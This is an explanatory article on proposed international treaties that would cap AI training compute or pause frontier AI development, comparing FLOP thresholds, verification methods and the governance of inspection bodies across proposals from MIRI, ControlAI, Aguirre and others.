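# Inspection bodies for treaties that cap AI computing or pause AI development

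## What a compute cap is and why its authors want inspectors

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or on how fast the machines that train it may run. Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements based on such a cap. Some drafts would stop only the largest projects, while others would pause all work on the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. Most drafts provide for an inspection body, which is an international organisation or a joint arrangement of states that checks whether the parties are complying.

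The drafts grew out of a fear that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Many AI researchers rate the danger much lower. That dispute matters a great deal to whether a cap is worthwhile, but less to whether anyone could police one, which depends on chips, buildings and access.

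### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. In training, the developer sets those numbers by feeding the model text, images or program code, measuring how wrong its guesses are, adjusting every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Post-training then adjusts the same numbers further so that the model follows instructions or works through problems. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, which leaves the numbers unchanged. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a hall full of AI chips is not in itself evidence of a treaty violation.

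All of this is arithmetic. The unit for counting it is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP/s is a speed: how many such steps a chip or a cluster of chips gets through in a second.) For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the training total *C* with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

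Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer picks both numbers before training starts, so it knows the rough total in advance.

Inspectors can also estimate the figure from the hardware. NVIDIA's H100, the chip that MIRI uses as its yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A thousand of them would need at least 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and closer to a month in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore put an upper bound on the training done there without reading any code. Much of the case that inspection is possible depends on that bound. Chips run faster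 at lower precision, so a treaty has to specify which operations it counts.

### Why computing is the thing to count

An AI developer needs algorithms, data and computing. Algorithms and data are information that people can copy, email or carry across borders in their heads, while computing needs physical machines. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, one of the earliest cap proposals, add that algorithms and data will change from one generation of AI to the next, but every generation will need computing power. Regulators can therefore write a rule about computing without predicting which design comes next.

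*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, describes computing as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase from an earlier paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues. It is detectable because large training runs happen in data centres, which are hard to hide. These buildings hold thousands of chips, along with their power supply, cooling and the fast network that lets them work on one model. Computing is excludable because a government can keep chips out of someone's hands, which it cannot do with an idea. It is quantifiable because the total is a number, so it is possible to set a limit and tell whether someone has crossed it.

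The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. MIRI notes a further bottleneck in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Cost also limits the number of buyers. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. That was in 2023, and investment in data centres has grown sharply since. Even so, MIRI repeats a 2025 estimate that developers had trained only about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first of which was GPT-4.

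The case for linking computing to danger rests on "scaling laws", the observation that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues report the criticism that these laws are patterns in past data and not laws of nature, so the FLOP total is at best a rough proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computing every year, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a fixed threshold could eventually become unworkable as capable models get smaller and cheaper. They propose lowering the threshold over time. MIRI would also restrict some AI research, because progress in algorithms weakens any cap.

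### Verification, and what "safeguards" means

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. Nuclear governance has a useful vocabulary for this, but its English terms are easy to confuse.

At a nuclear power station, *safety* means preventing accidents, for example by keeping the cooling working and training staff to respond if it fails. *Security* means keeping out thieves and saboteurs. *Safeguards* are checks that the state is keeping its own pledge, for example that nobody is secretly removing spent fuel to extract plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out these checks by counting and measuring nuclear material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running. A government normally wants its reactors safe and secure and will welcome help with both, but safeguards exist to detect cheating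 by the government itself.

AI has its own versions of safety, security and safeguards. A company that tests whether its model would help someone make a pathogen is doing safety work, and a company that protects its weights from hackers is doing security work. A cap treaty calls for safeguards, which check whether a state, perhaps through its army or a friendly company, is training a model above the limit while denying it. A state's own regulator, however competent, can't settle this for a rival state, because it answers to the government under suspicion.

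The nuclear comparison has an important limit, because instruments can detect plutonium, but a finished AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives and looks like any other file. MIRI acknowledges that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so its draft concentrates on chips. Inspectors would mostly check the means of making a forbidden model, and would have only a poor chance of finding the model itself once it existed.

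### The proposals, from 2023 to 2025

The first cap proposals appeared in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of task. Everyone else would be banned from training runs above a set size. States would enforce the ban through orders to cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to any of this, and it leaves the legislative detail to others. On verification, it says little more than that signatories would be responsible for checking each other.

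*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for the same summit, combined MAGIC with a prohibition above a high threshold, regulation between that and a lower threshold, and no regulation below the lower one. It also called for a "kill switch", meaning the practical ability to halt a training run or withdraw a deployed model quickly, with regular drills to time how long it took.

A draft treaty followed within weeks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023; later papers credit Akash Wasil as co-author) has fourteen articles and draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers both military and civilian AI, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of chips. Miotti recognises that somebody must check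 the declared sites and, separately, look for secret ones, but the treaty creates no body to do either. The parties only promise to negotiate in good faith towards an agency and a protocol for admitting independent evaluators. Miotti had no existing organisation to name as inspector, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could rely on the IAEA, which had existed for a decade.

In 2024 Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Countries would first adopt measures in national law meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undermining those measures, and only after that build powerful AI that people can control.

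The 2025 proposals took different approaches. Scholefield and colleagues ended their review with a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the mildest of the group. Projects that crossed its compute threshold would face rigorous oversight instead of a ban, though a network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project if audits showed unacceptable risk. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focused on the mechanisms for a "pause button", including limits built into chips and ways to track chips through the supply chain. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, expanded a 2023 essay into *Keep the Future Human*, which calls for caps on training compute and on how fast a finished system may run.

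MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025, and much of the text deals with inspection. The agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. Signatories would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, open chip factories to monitoring and let a technical body verify what the chips are doing. They could also request short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Each article cites precedents, which range from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the missile agreements of the late Cold War. States have accepted comparable intrusions before, but the methods may not carry over to chips, and the draft assigns the new body to develop better methods for some of the checking.

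### The reasoning the authors share

The proposals differ in how much they would forbid, but most of them justify inspectors with similar reasoning, which starts from the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. Scaling laws forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as computing grows, but they do not predict the size at which a model will become able to, say, break into a power company's network. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that some abilities were discovered only after millions of people were using a model.

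Hausenloy and colleagues argue against waiting until a model is trained to test it, because a system may improve rapidly during training and could become dangerous before a tester arrives. Miotti and Wasil argue that to clear a model, an evaluator would need a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and that nobody has either. Scholefield and colleagues broadly agree about the state of current testing, noting that a change in how a tester words the prompt can shift a model's score considerably, but they still include audits in their treaty. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. If he is right, tests can clear weak models but can't settle whether strong ones are dangerous.

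I think the two camps in these texts disagree less about the quality of the tests than about who has to prove what.

Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do in other hazardous industries. If the developer must show that a model is safe, and nobody knows how to show it, the default is to stop. People then need a limit they can measure beforehand to know where to stop, and the amount of computing provides one. If the regulator must instead show that a model is dangerous, a cap looks like a ban on things that nobody has proved harmful.

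MIRI describes a coordination problem in which no state gains from a superintelligence that escapes control, but each fears falling behind if it holds back alone. A promise does little to ease that fear. Miotti and Wasil complain that AI companies' voluntary safety policies let a company drop its limits when it thinks a competitor is being reckless, and a promise between governments could collapse in the same way, on mere suspicion. Inspectors give each side evidence about whether the others are complying. MIRI adds that a government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres, so evidence of compliance could also prevent a war that started by mistake.

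Arms controllers usually ask whether inspectors would catch a serious violation early enough for the other parties to respond, so this argument does not require certain detection.

### The political position in December 2026

No such treaty exists, but pressure for some kind of slowdown has grown, partly from inside the industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments related to a proposed slowdown, which is the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Such a slowdown falls well short of what the treaties would require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November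 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a general pause.

The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not on a compute cap. In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue carries no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged cooperation on safety, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent said the next day that both had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US Commerce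 Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So Washington is already using the chip bottleneck, but to stay ahead of China rather than to hold both countries to a limit. MIRI never expected governments to adopt its draft straight away, and the earlier steps it suggests include a communication channel. They also include advance notice of major training runs and joint trials of verification methods, neither of which the two governments have announced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

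## Setting the limit

An inspection body can't find anyone in breach until the parties agree on a limit, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest is in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train an existing model. Without that last rule, a developer could download a strong model whose weights are public and keep training it.

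Anthony Aguirre would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He also asks developers to report the computing used for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* uses the same two thresholds but requires a licence above the lower one, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

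That comparison also lists a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper itself only mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny, not a prohibition. Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the ban listed in the later one may well reflect what the group had in mind.

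| Proposal | Training banned above | Supervision begins at | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, only in declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure of their own | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
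| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | Reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰, both for running models |

Some of the rules concern ability instead of computing. Article I of the MIRI draft forbids the parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", and the definitions describe it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not wait for proof of that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, would require a developer to hold a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however much computing it takes. Aguirre, in the *Appendixes* to his essay, sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before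 training a system strong in all three.

### From speed to total

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can count the operations those chips have performed, so the proposals pair a limit on the total with a limit on speed. The link between the two is a division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves in practice. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside a declared site is 16 H100s. At 8-bit precision an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate, and Scher and colleagues assume that the cluster manages half of that. The 16 chips then get through about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't help a developer cheat the count, because the draft counts 8-bit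 operations in full.)

So MIRI accepts that people will train models of 10²² FLOP undetected, and relies on two years being too long for a forbidden run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls such a run unprecedentedly long and says only that someone "might" detect it. The post-training limit fits the cluster size less well. The same 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so the easiest serious breach is probably to download a strong model that fits in the chips' memory and spend ten weeks improving it.

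Several small clusters could also share a job. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on a task together, however slow the connection, but an inspector would have to notice them doing so. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for this kind of distributed training about a hundredfold. Ten clusters of 16 chips would cut the two years to 73 days if the slow links didn't reduce their speed.

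*A Narrow Path* allows much bigger machines. Its ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is roughly 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster would take about 3.2 years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP at full use, and more than six at half use, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice the run. But a cluster just under the licensing line of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, would need no licence and at full use could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the biggest run MIRI would allow anywhere, in 116 days.

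Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, not to training one, so dividing his training cap by it, which gives 116 days, does not show how quickly a developer could reach the cap. The *Appendixes* define the rate as the computing used for the next output divided by the time taken to produce it, and the rule is aimed at a system that thinks extremely fast. It would not stop a training cluster from running at 10²¹ FLOP/s and hitting the training cap in under 12 days. A separate hardware rule covers training. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing. A developer just under that line could, without registering anything, use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 46 days, which is MIRI's estimate of the computing for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best available in early 2025.

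*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives two example thresholds that work poorly together, a speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster running at the speed threshold passes the total in 28 hours, and a cluster a tenth as fast passes it in 12 days without reaching the speed threshold.

### How the number drifts

All of these calculations treat the computing needed for a given ability as fixed, but it falls every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on past language models, that the requirement fell about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when a treaty begins takes about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. After a little over four years, it takes less than 10²² FLOP, the lower limit of MIRI's monitoring.

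The cluster that inspectors need to worry about shrinks at the same pace, from sixteen H100s at the start to less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

The computing needed can also fall suddenly. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Gradual progress gives the parties time to see the treaty weakening, but another invention like the transformer might not. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a wholly different approach to AI needed far fewer chips.

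The threefold figure comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research. MIRI wrote that in more recent data the trend "appears to be much faster", but gave no rate. If the real figure were tenfold a year, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would fall below the monitoring threshold in two years instead of four. AI-assisted research could raise the rate further. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of its own development would find more efficient algorithms to make up for restricted hardware. Anyone setting a cap now should therefore treat threefold a year as a low estimate.

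As chips improve, a fixed speed limit gets stricter because it covers smaller and cheaper clusters every year, which means more sites to inspect. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. A fixed limit on total training compute gets looser, since it allows more capable models every year.

MIRI would slow the drift by banning some research and allowing monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. No run above 10²² FLOP could lawfully use an algorithm invented after the treaty. MIRI describes the remaining risk as a gamble, which involves two separate bets. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty starts. The second is that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

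### Is FLOP good enough as a measure?

Critics call FLOP a crude proxy, and the people proposing caps mostly agree. MIRI grants that a model trained on good data with good algorithms can outperform one that used more computing and worse data. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

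MIRI defends FLOP limits as better suited to this job than the alternatives. It would rather limit abilities directly, but these can be tested only after training, while the FLOP total is known beforehand. It also argues that FLOP would become a better proxy for ability under a treaty that restricted research, since much of the mismatch between the two comes from changing algorithms.

A compute threshold can select models for further scrutiny or set the level above which training is banned, and support for the first use doesn't extend to the second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article by Pistillo and colleagues (2025), defends thresholds as one of the best available ways to select models for scrutiny. Mistakes matter less in that use, because a harmless model caught by the threshold is only delayed by a review. Under a ban, the harmless model never gets trained,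 and a dangerous one just below the line may be what the treaty was meant to prevent. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends different metrics for different decisions, so a threshold for pausing development need not use the same measure as one for extra scrutiny. It also recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. FLOP meets those two criteria better than any other measure in these proposals.

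#### Which operations count

The MIRI draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and large searches for good training settings. Aguirre's total is broader and includes every computation that could have affected the result, starting with the preparation of the data.

The difference matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Aguirre adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. MIRI's definition of a training run doesn't mention the larger model, so a developer could apparently distil a powerful pre-treaty model into a new one using less than 10²² FLOP and report nothing. Aguirre's rule would cover such a model, but enforcing it would take a different kind of evidence, because counting chips at a site doesn't show where the training data came from.

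#### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This method falls under MIRI's cap because it adjusts the model's parameters, but nobody knows how much ability each operation adds. MIRI considers the relationship between computing and ability fairly well studied for pre-training, the first long stage on a large dataset, and very uncertain for everything afterwards. The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training looks more like a hedge against that uncertainty than the result of a calculation.

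The threshold may also have a loophole, because the draft's definitions don't specify whether the computing used in successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could improve an old model indefinitely through weekly runs of just under 10²² FLOP each without ever having to report them. A sentence in the treaty could fix this, but only for developers who keep honest records.

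Heavy use of inference is harder to deal with. OpenAI's o-series models, which began in 2024, gave better answers when they did more computing before replying. This computing does not change a model's parameters, so limits on training do not cover it. Scher and colleagues describe the o-series as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on huge training runs. They say that if a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference already existed, governments would have to control inference as well. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously meet a related test, which is whether running them would be enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the decision to cap only training relies on that judgement still being true.

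Aguirre's limit on output speed does address inference, but the limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s working for a single system. Monitoring what models do as they run is another, more intrusive option. Inference is probably the most serious problem with using FLOP, because more careful counting wouldn't solve it.

### A cap below models already in use

MIRI's limit is below the training compute of some models that people can already download. The institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and it counts between 50 and 100 models above its cap by mid-2025. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, which many companies could afford. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP and that California's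 SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10²⁶. The reader expected politicians to dismiss a much lower number, but also suspected that lawmakers had chosen theirs for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI's author agreed with that suspicion.

The obvious objection to MIRI's cap is that these models haven't caused a catastrophe, and MIRI itself didn't consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI replies partly that people could keep using the old models, and partly that a treaty would take one or two years to come into force, by which time the same amount of computing would produce more capable models. If efficiency triples each year, it grows ninefold in two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the treaty's first day would then match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. On that arithmetic, the cap would hold new models somewhere near the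 level of the good public models of 2025, a smaller step backwards than the raw number suggests. Faster efficiency gains would allow even more capable models under the same cap.

MIRI's remaining argument is that if nobody knows where the danger begins, the parties should set the cap well below any plausible guess. This persuades only people who already think the danger is grave, because a cap that is too low also rules out useful systems, as MIRI acknowledges.

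Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because he intends it only to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and would instead regulate AGI through strict legal liability and licensing. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, because it expects superintelligence to follow quickly. If MIRI is right about the speed, a 10²⁷ cap leaves very little room between the systems Aguirre would regulate and the ones he would ban.

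The lower limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips doing a 10²⁶ run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a 10²⁴ run, but admits it gave the difference little weight. It doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting undeclared chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as clusters get smaller. Another of MIRI's commenters argued that if 10²⁰ FLOP (about 27 hours on one H100) were enough for superintelligence, no cap would be practical to enforce, so a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

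### Exemptions

The MIRI draft lets its technical body exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the body's director-general considers safe. An exempt project could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

An exemption seems reasonable for self-driving cars, since a system that learns from road video is unlikely to turn into a superintelligence. Medicine is less clear, because a model that reads X-rays is narrow, but one that discusses a patient's history with a doctor is a general language model with extra medical training. Exemptions are also in tension with MIRI's reason for counting FLOP, which is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training. To grant an exemption, the director-general has to make something close to that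 prediction. The draft offers some protection, because either the United States or China can veto an exemption. For monitored runs, inspectors see the code and data first, and the technical body can halt the training if the model shows worrying abilities. How much the exemption weakens the rule would then depend on whether inspectors can tell from a training set how general the model will be.

A much larger exemption appears in plans for a single authorised laboratory, such as the MAGIC consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as sending all frontier development through one international entity; he would endorse that, but thinks it needs more political will than his own plan. Supporters argue that a laboratory without rivals is free to stop when it sees trouble. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including an international body, knows how to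 align advanced AI with human values. A monopoly helps a lot if the main problem is rushed development, but if the technical problem is too hard at present, the consortium builds the same dangerous system a few years later.

A consortium would simplify one part of an inspector's work, because any run above the cap outside the consortium would be a breach. But it would also keep developing better algorithms, and each one that leaked would reduce the computing an outsider needs for the same result. MIRI doesn't rule the idea out permanently, and includes a cautious, globally monitored project among its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

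### Who may change the number

Someone needs the power to change a cap as it becomes outdated. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can veto them. The director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

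The director-general's emergency power to lower the cap is hardly needed for gradual improvements in algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, the computing needed for a given ability falls by about 9% in 30 days. The power makes more sense for a sudden invention. To offset another saving as large as the transformer's, the director-general would have to cut the cap immediately from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But either council member could let the cut expire a month later, and the member whose companies had mastered the new method would have a reason to do so.

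Other arrangements are vaguer. Aguirre would have an international agency agree the limits with the signatories. The agency could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable safety guarantees. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel, and point to the EU, where the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Unlike a treaty body, however, the Commission doesn't need a rival superpower to agree to its changes.

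Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest a method for choosing the new cap. The panel would give models a broad set of tests. When a model reached a known score with less computing than earlier models needed, the panel would adjust the cap, leaving a wide margin because the tests are imprecise. MIRI hopes to learn something similar by monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Both methods depend on models that someone has declared or published. If a state found a better algorithm and kept it secret, neither method would detect the improvement, and the cap would not change.

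## Setting up the inspection body: who governs it and what access it has

Whoever can veto a change to the cap usually also controls other matters, such as who heads the inspection body, how much it may spend and where its staff may go. Some proposals would create an independent agency open to every country, modeled on the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft would instead put the United States and China in charge. They would share a technical staff, and each would also check the other with its own inspectors and intelligence services.

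### An agency open to every country

Miotti's 2023 treaty only outlines the agency that its parties promise to negotiate. The agency would verify compliance and adjust the compute cap, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as MIRI's. It would also study how to control very powerful AI systems, and the ban could end once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build them safely. These jobs conflict, because the agency enforcing the ban would also be the laboratory that gains most from its end. The treaty also requires states to report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the states most likely to be suspected, both hold vetoes.

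*A Narrow Path* at least names its body, the International AI Safety Commission, which would administer the common limits.

The fullest design is the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), proposed in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty's drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. They borrow the agency's three organs from the OPCW. A Conference of the Parties, where each country has one vote, meets at least once a year to decide general policy and adopt the budget. An Executive Council of 15 countries supervises the work, and a Technical Secretariat carries it out under a director-general, who serves four years and may serve four more.

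The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have fixed seats on the ISIA's council, and the conference elects the other ten members by region. Nobody has a veto. Appointing a director-general takes two-thirds of the votes, so the ten elected members could choose one against the wishes of all five permanent members. If the council can't reach consensus on technical rules, including the compute thresholds, within 24 hours, a majority of the members present decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise or lower the thresholds. Amending the treaty is much harder because any party can block an amendment.

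### Two governments and a shared staff

The MIRI draft keeps the director-general and the technical divisions but drops the conference. Its Executive Council starts with the United States and China, and both must agree on every decision, including the budget, the choice of director-general and the approval of challenge inspections. The council may invite other countries to join its debates and may later admit some as members. Until they are admitted, they have no vote, even on amendments to the agreement, which take effect as soon as the council agrees on them.

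The staff work for the Coalition Technical Body, which sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates inspections. The United States and China also each run their own verification, building on their intelligence services, and the technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered. The ISIA, by contrast, would be the main verifier and would share information about a declared training run only if it found a violation.

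The council in MIRI's proposal has only two members, the United States and China, so it can't rule against either one. This matters less than it would for a court, because the technical body serves more to share evidence than to judge violations. If the two governments disagree about the evidence, the council can't reach a decision, but each has seen the evidence and can act on its own conclusion. Scher and colleagues point out that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, also left verification to the parties.

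A more practical problem is that each council member has "veto power over decisions by the CTB", the technical body. Both governments must consent before a monitored training run starts, but as written, either could block an order to pause it, even if its own company is doing the training. Either could also block an order to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues may have intended the veto for changes to the rules, and negotiators could fix the clause by letting either government order a pause and requiring both to agree to lift it. A hostile government could then halt harmless projects, but the losses would be modest for runs below 10²⁴ FLOP.

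### Why MIRI changed the design

MIRI's authors do not present the second design as a correction of the first, but the two commentaries show most of the reasoning. The notes to the ISIA draft already describe the alternative. If Anyone Builds It concedes that a central agency needs more trust between countries, and that governments might not want to give one so much authority or might suspect its strongest members of controlling it. A treaty could instead start with the United States and China, centralise only a few functions and bring in other states later. The drafters chose the broad agency because they wanted to show what countries could do if leaders everywhere had recognised the danger. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, also proposed an international monitoring body in an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

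By November 2025, Scher and colleagues had made the alternative their main design. They argue that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month, compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, or the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists during the war with Japan. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as a weaker analogy because that stops a weapon from spreading to more countries, while MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers.

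That difference is probably the best argument against copying the IAEA, although the essay doesn't apply it to the choice of inspector. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. The IAEA has therefore never had to carry out the compulsory inspections in America or China that a compute cap would require in both.

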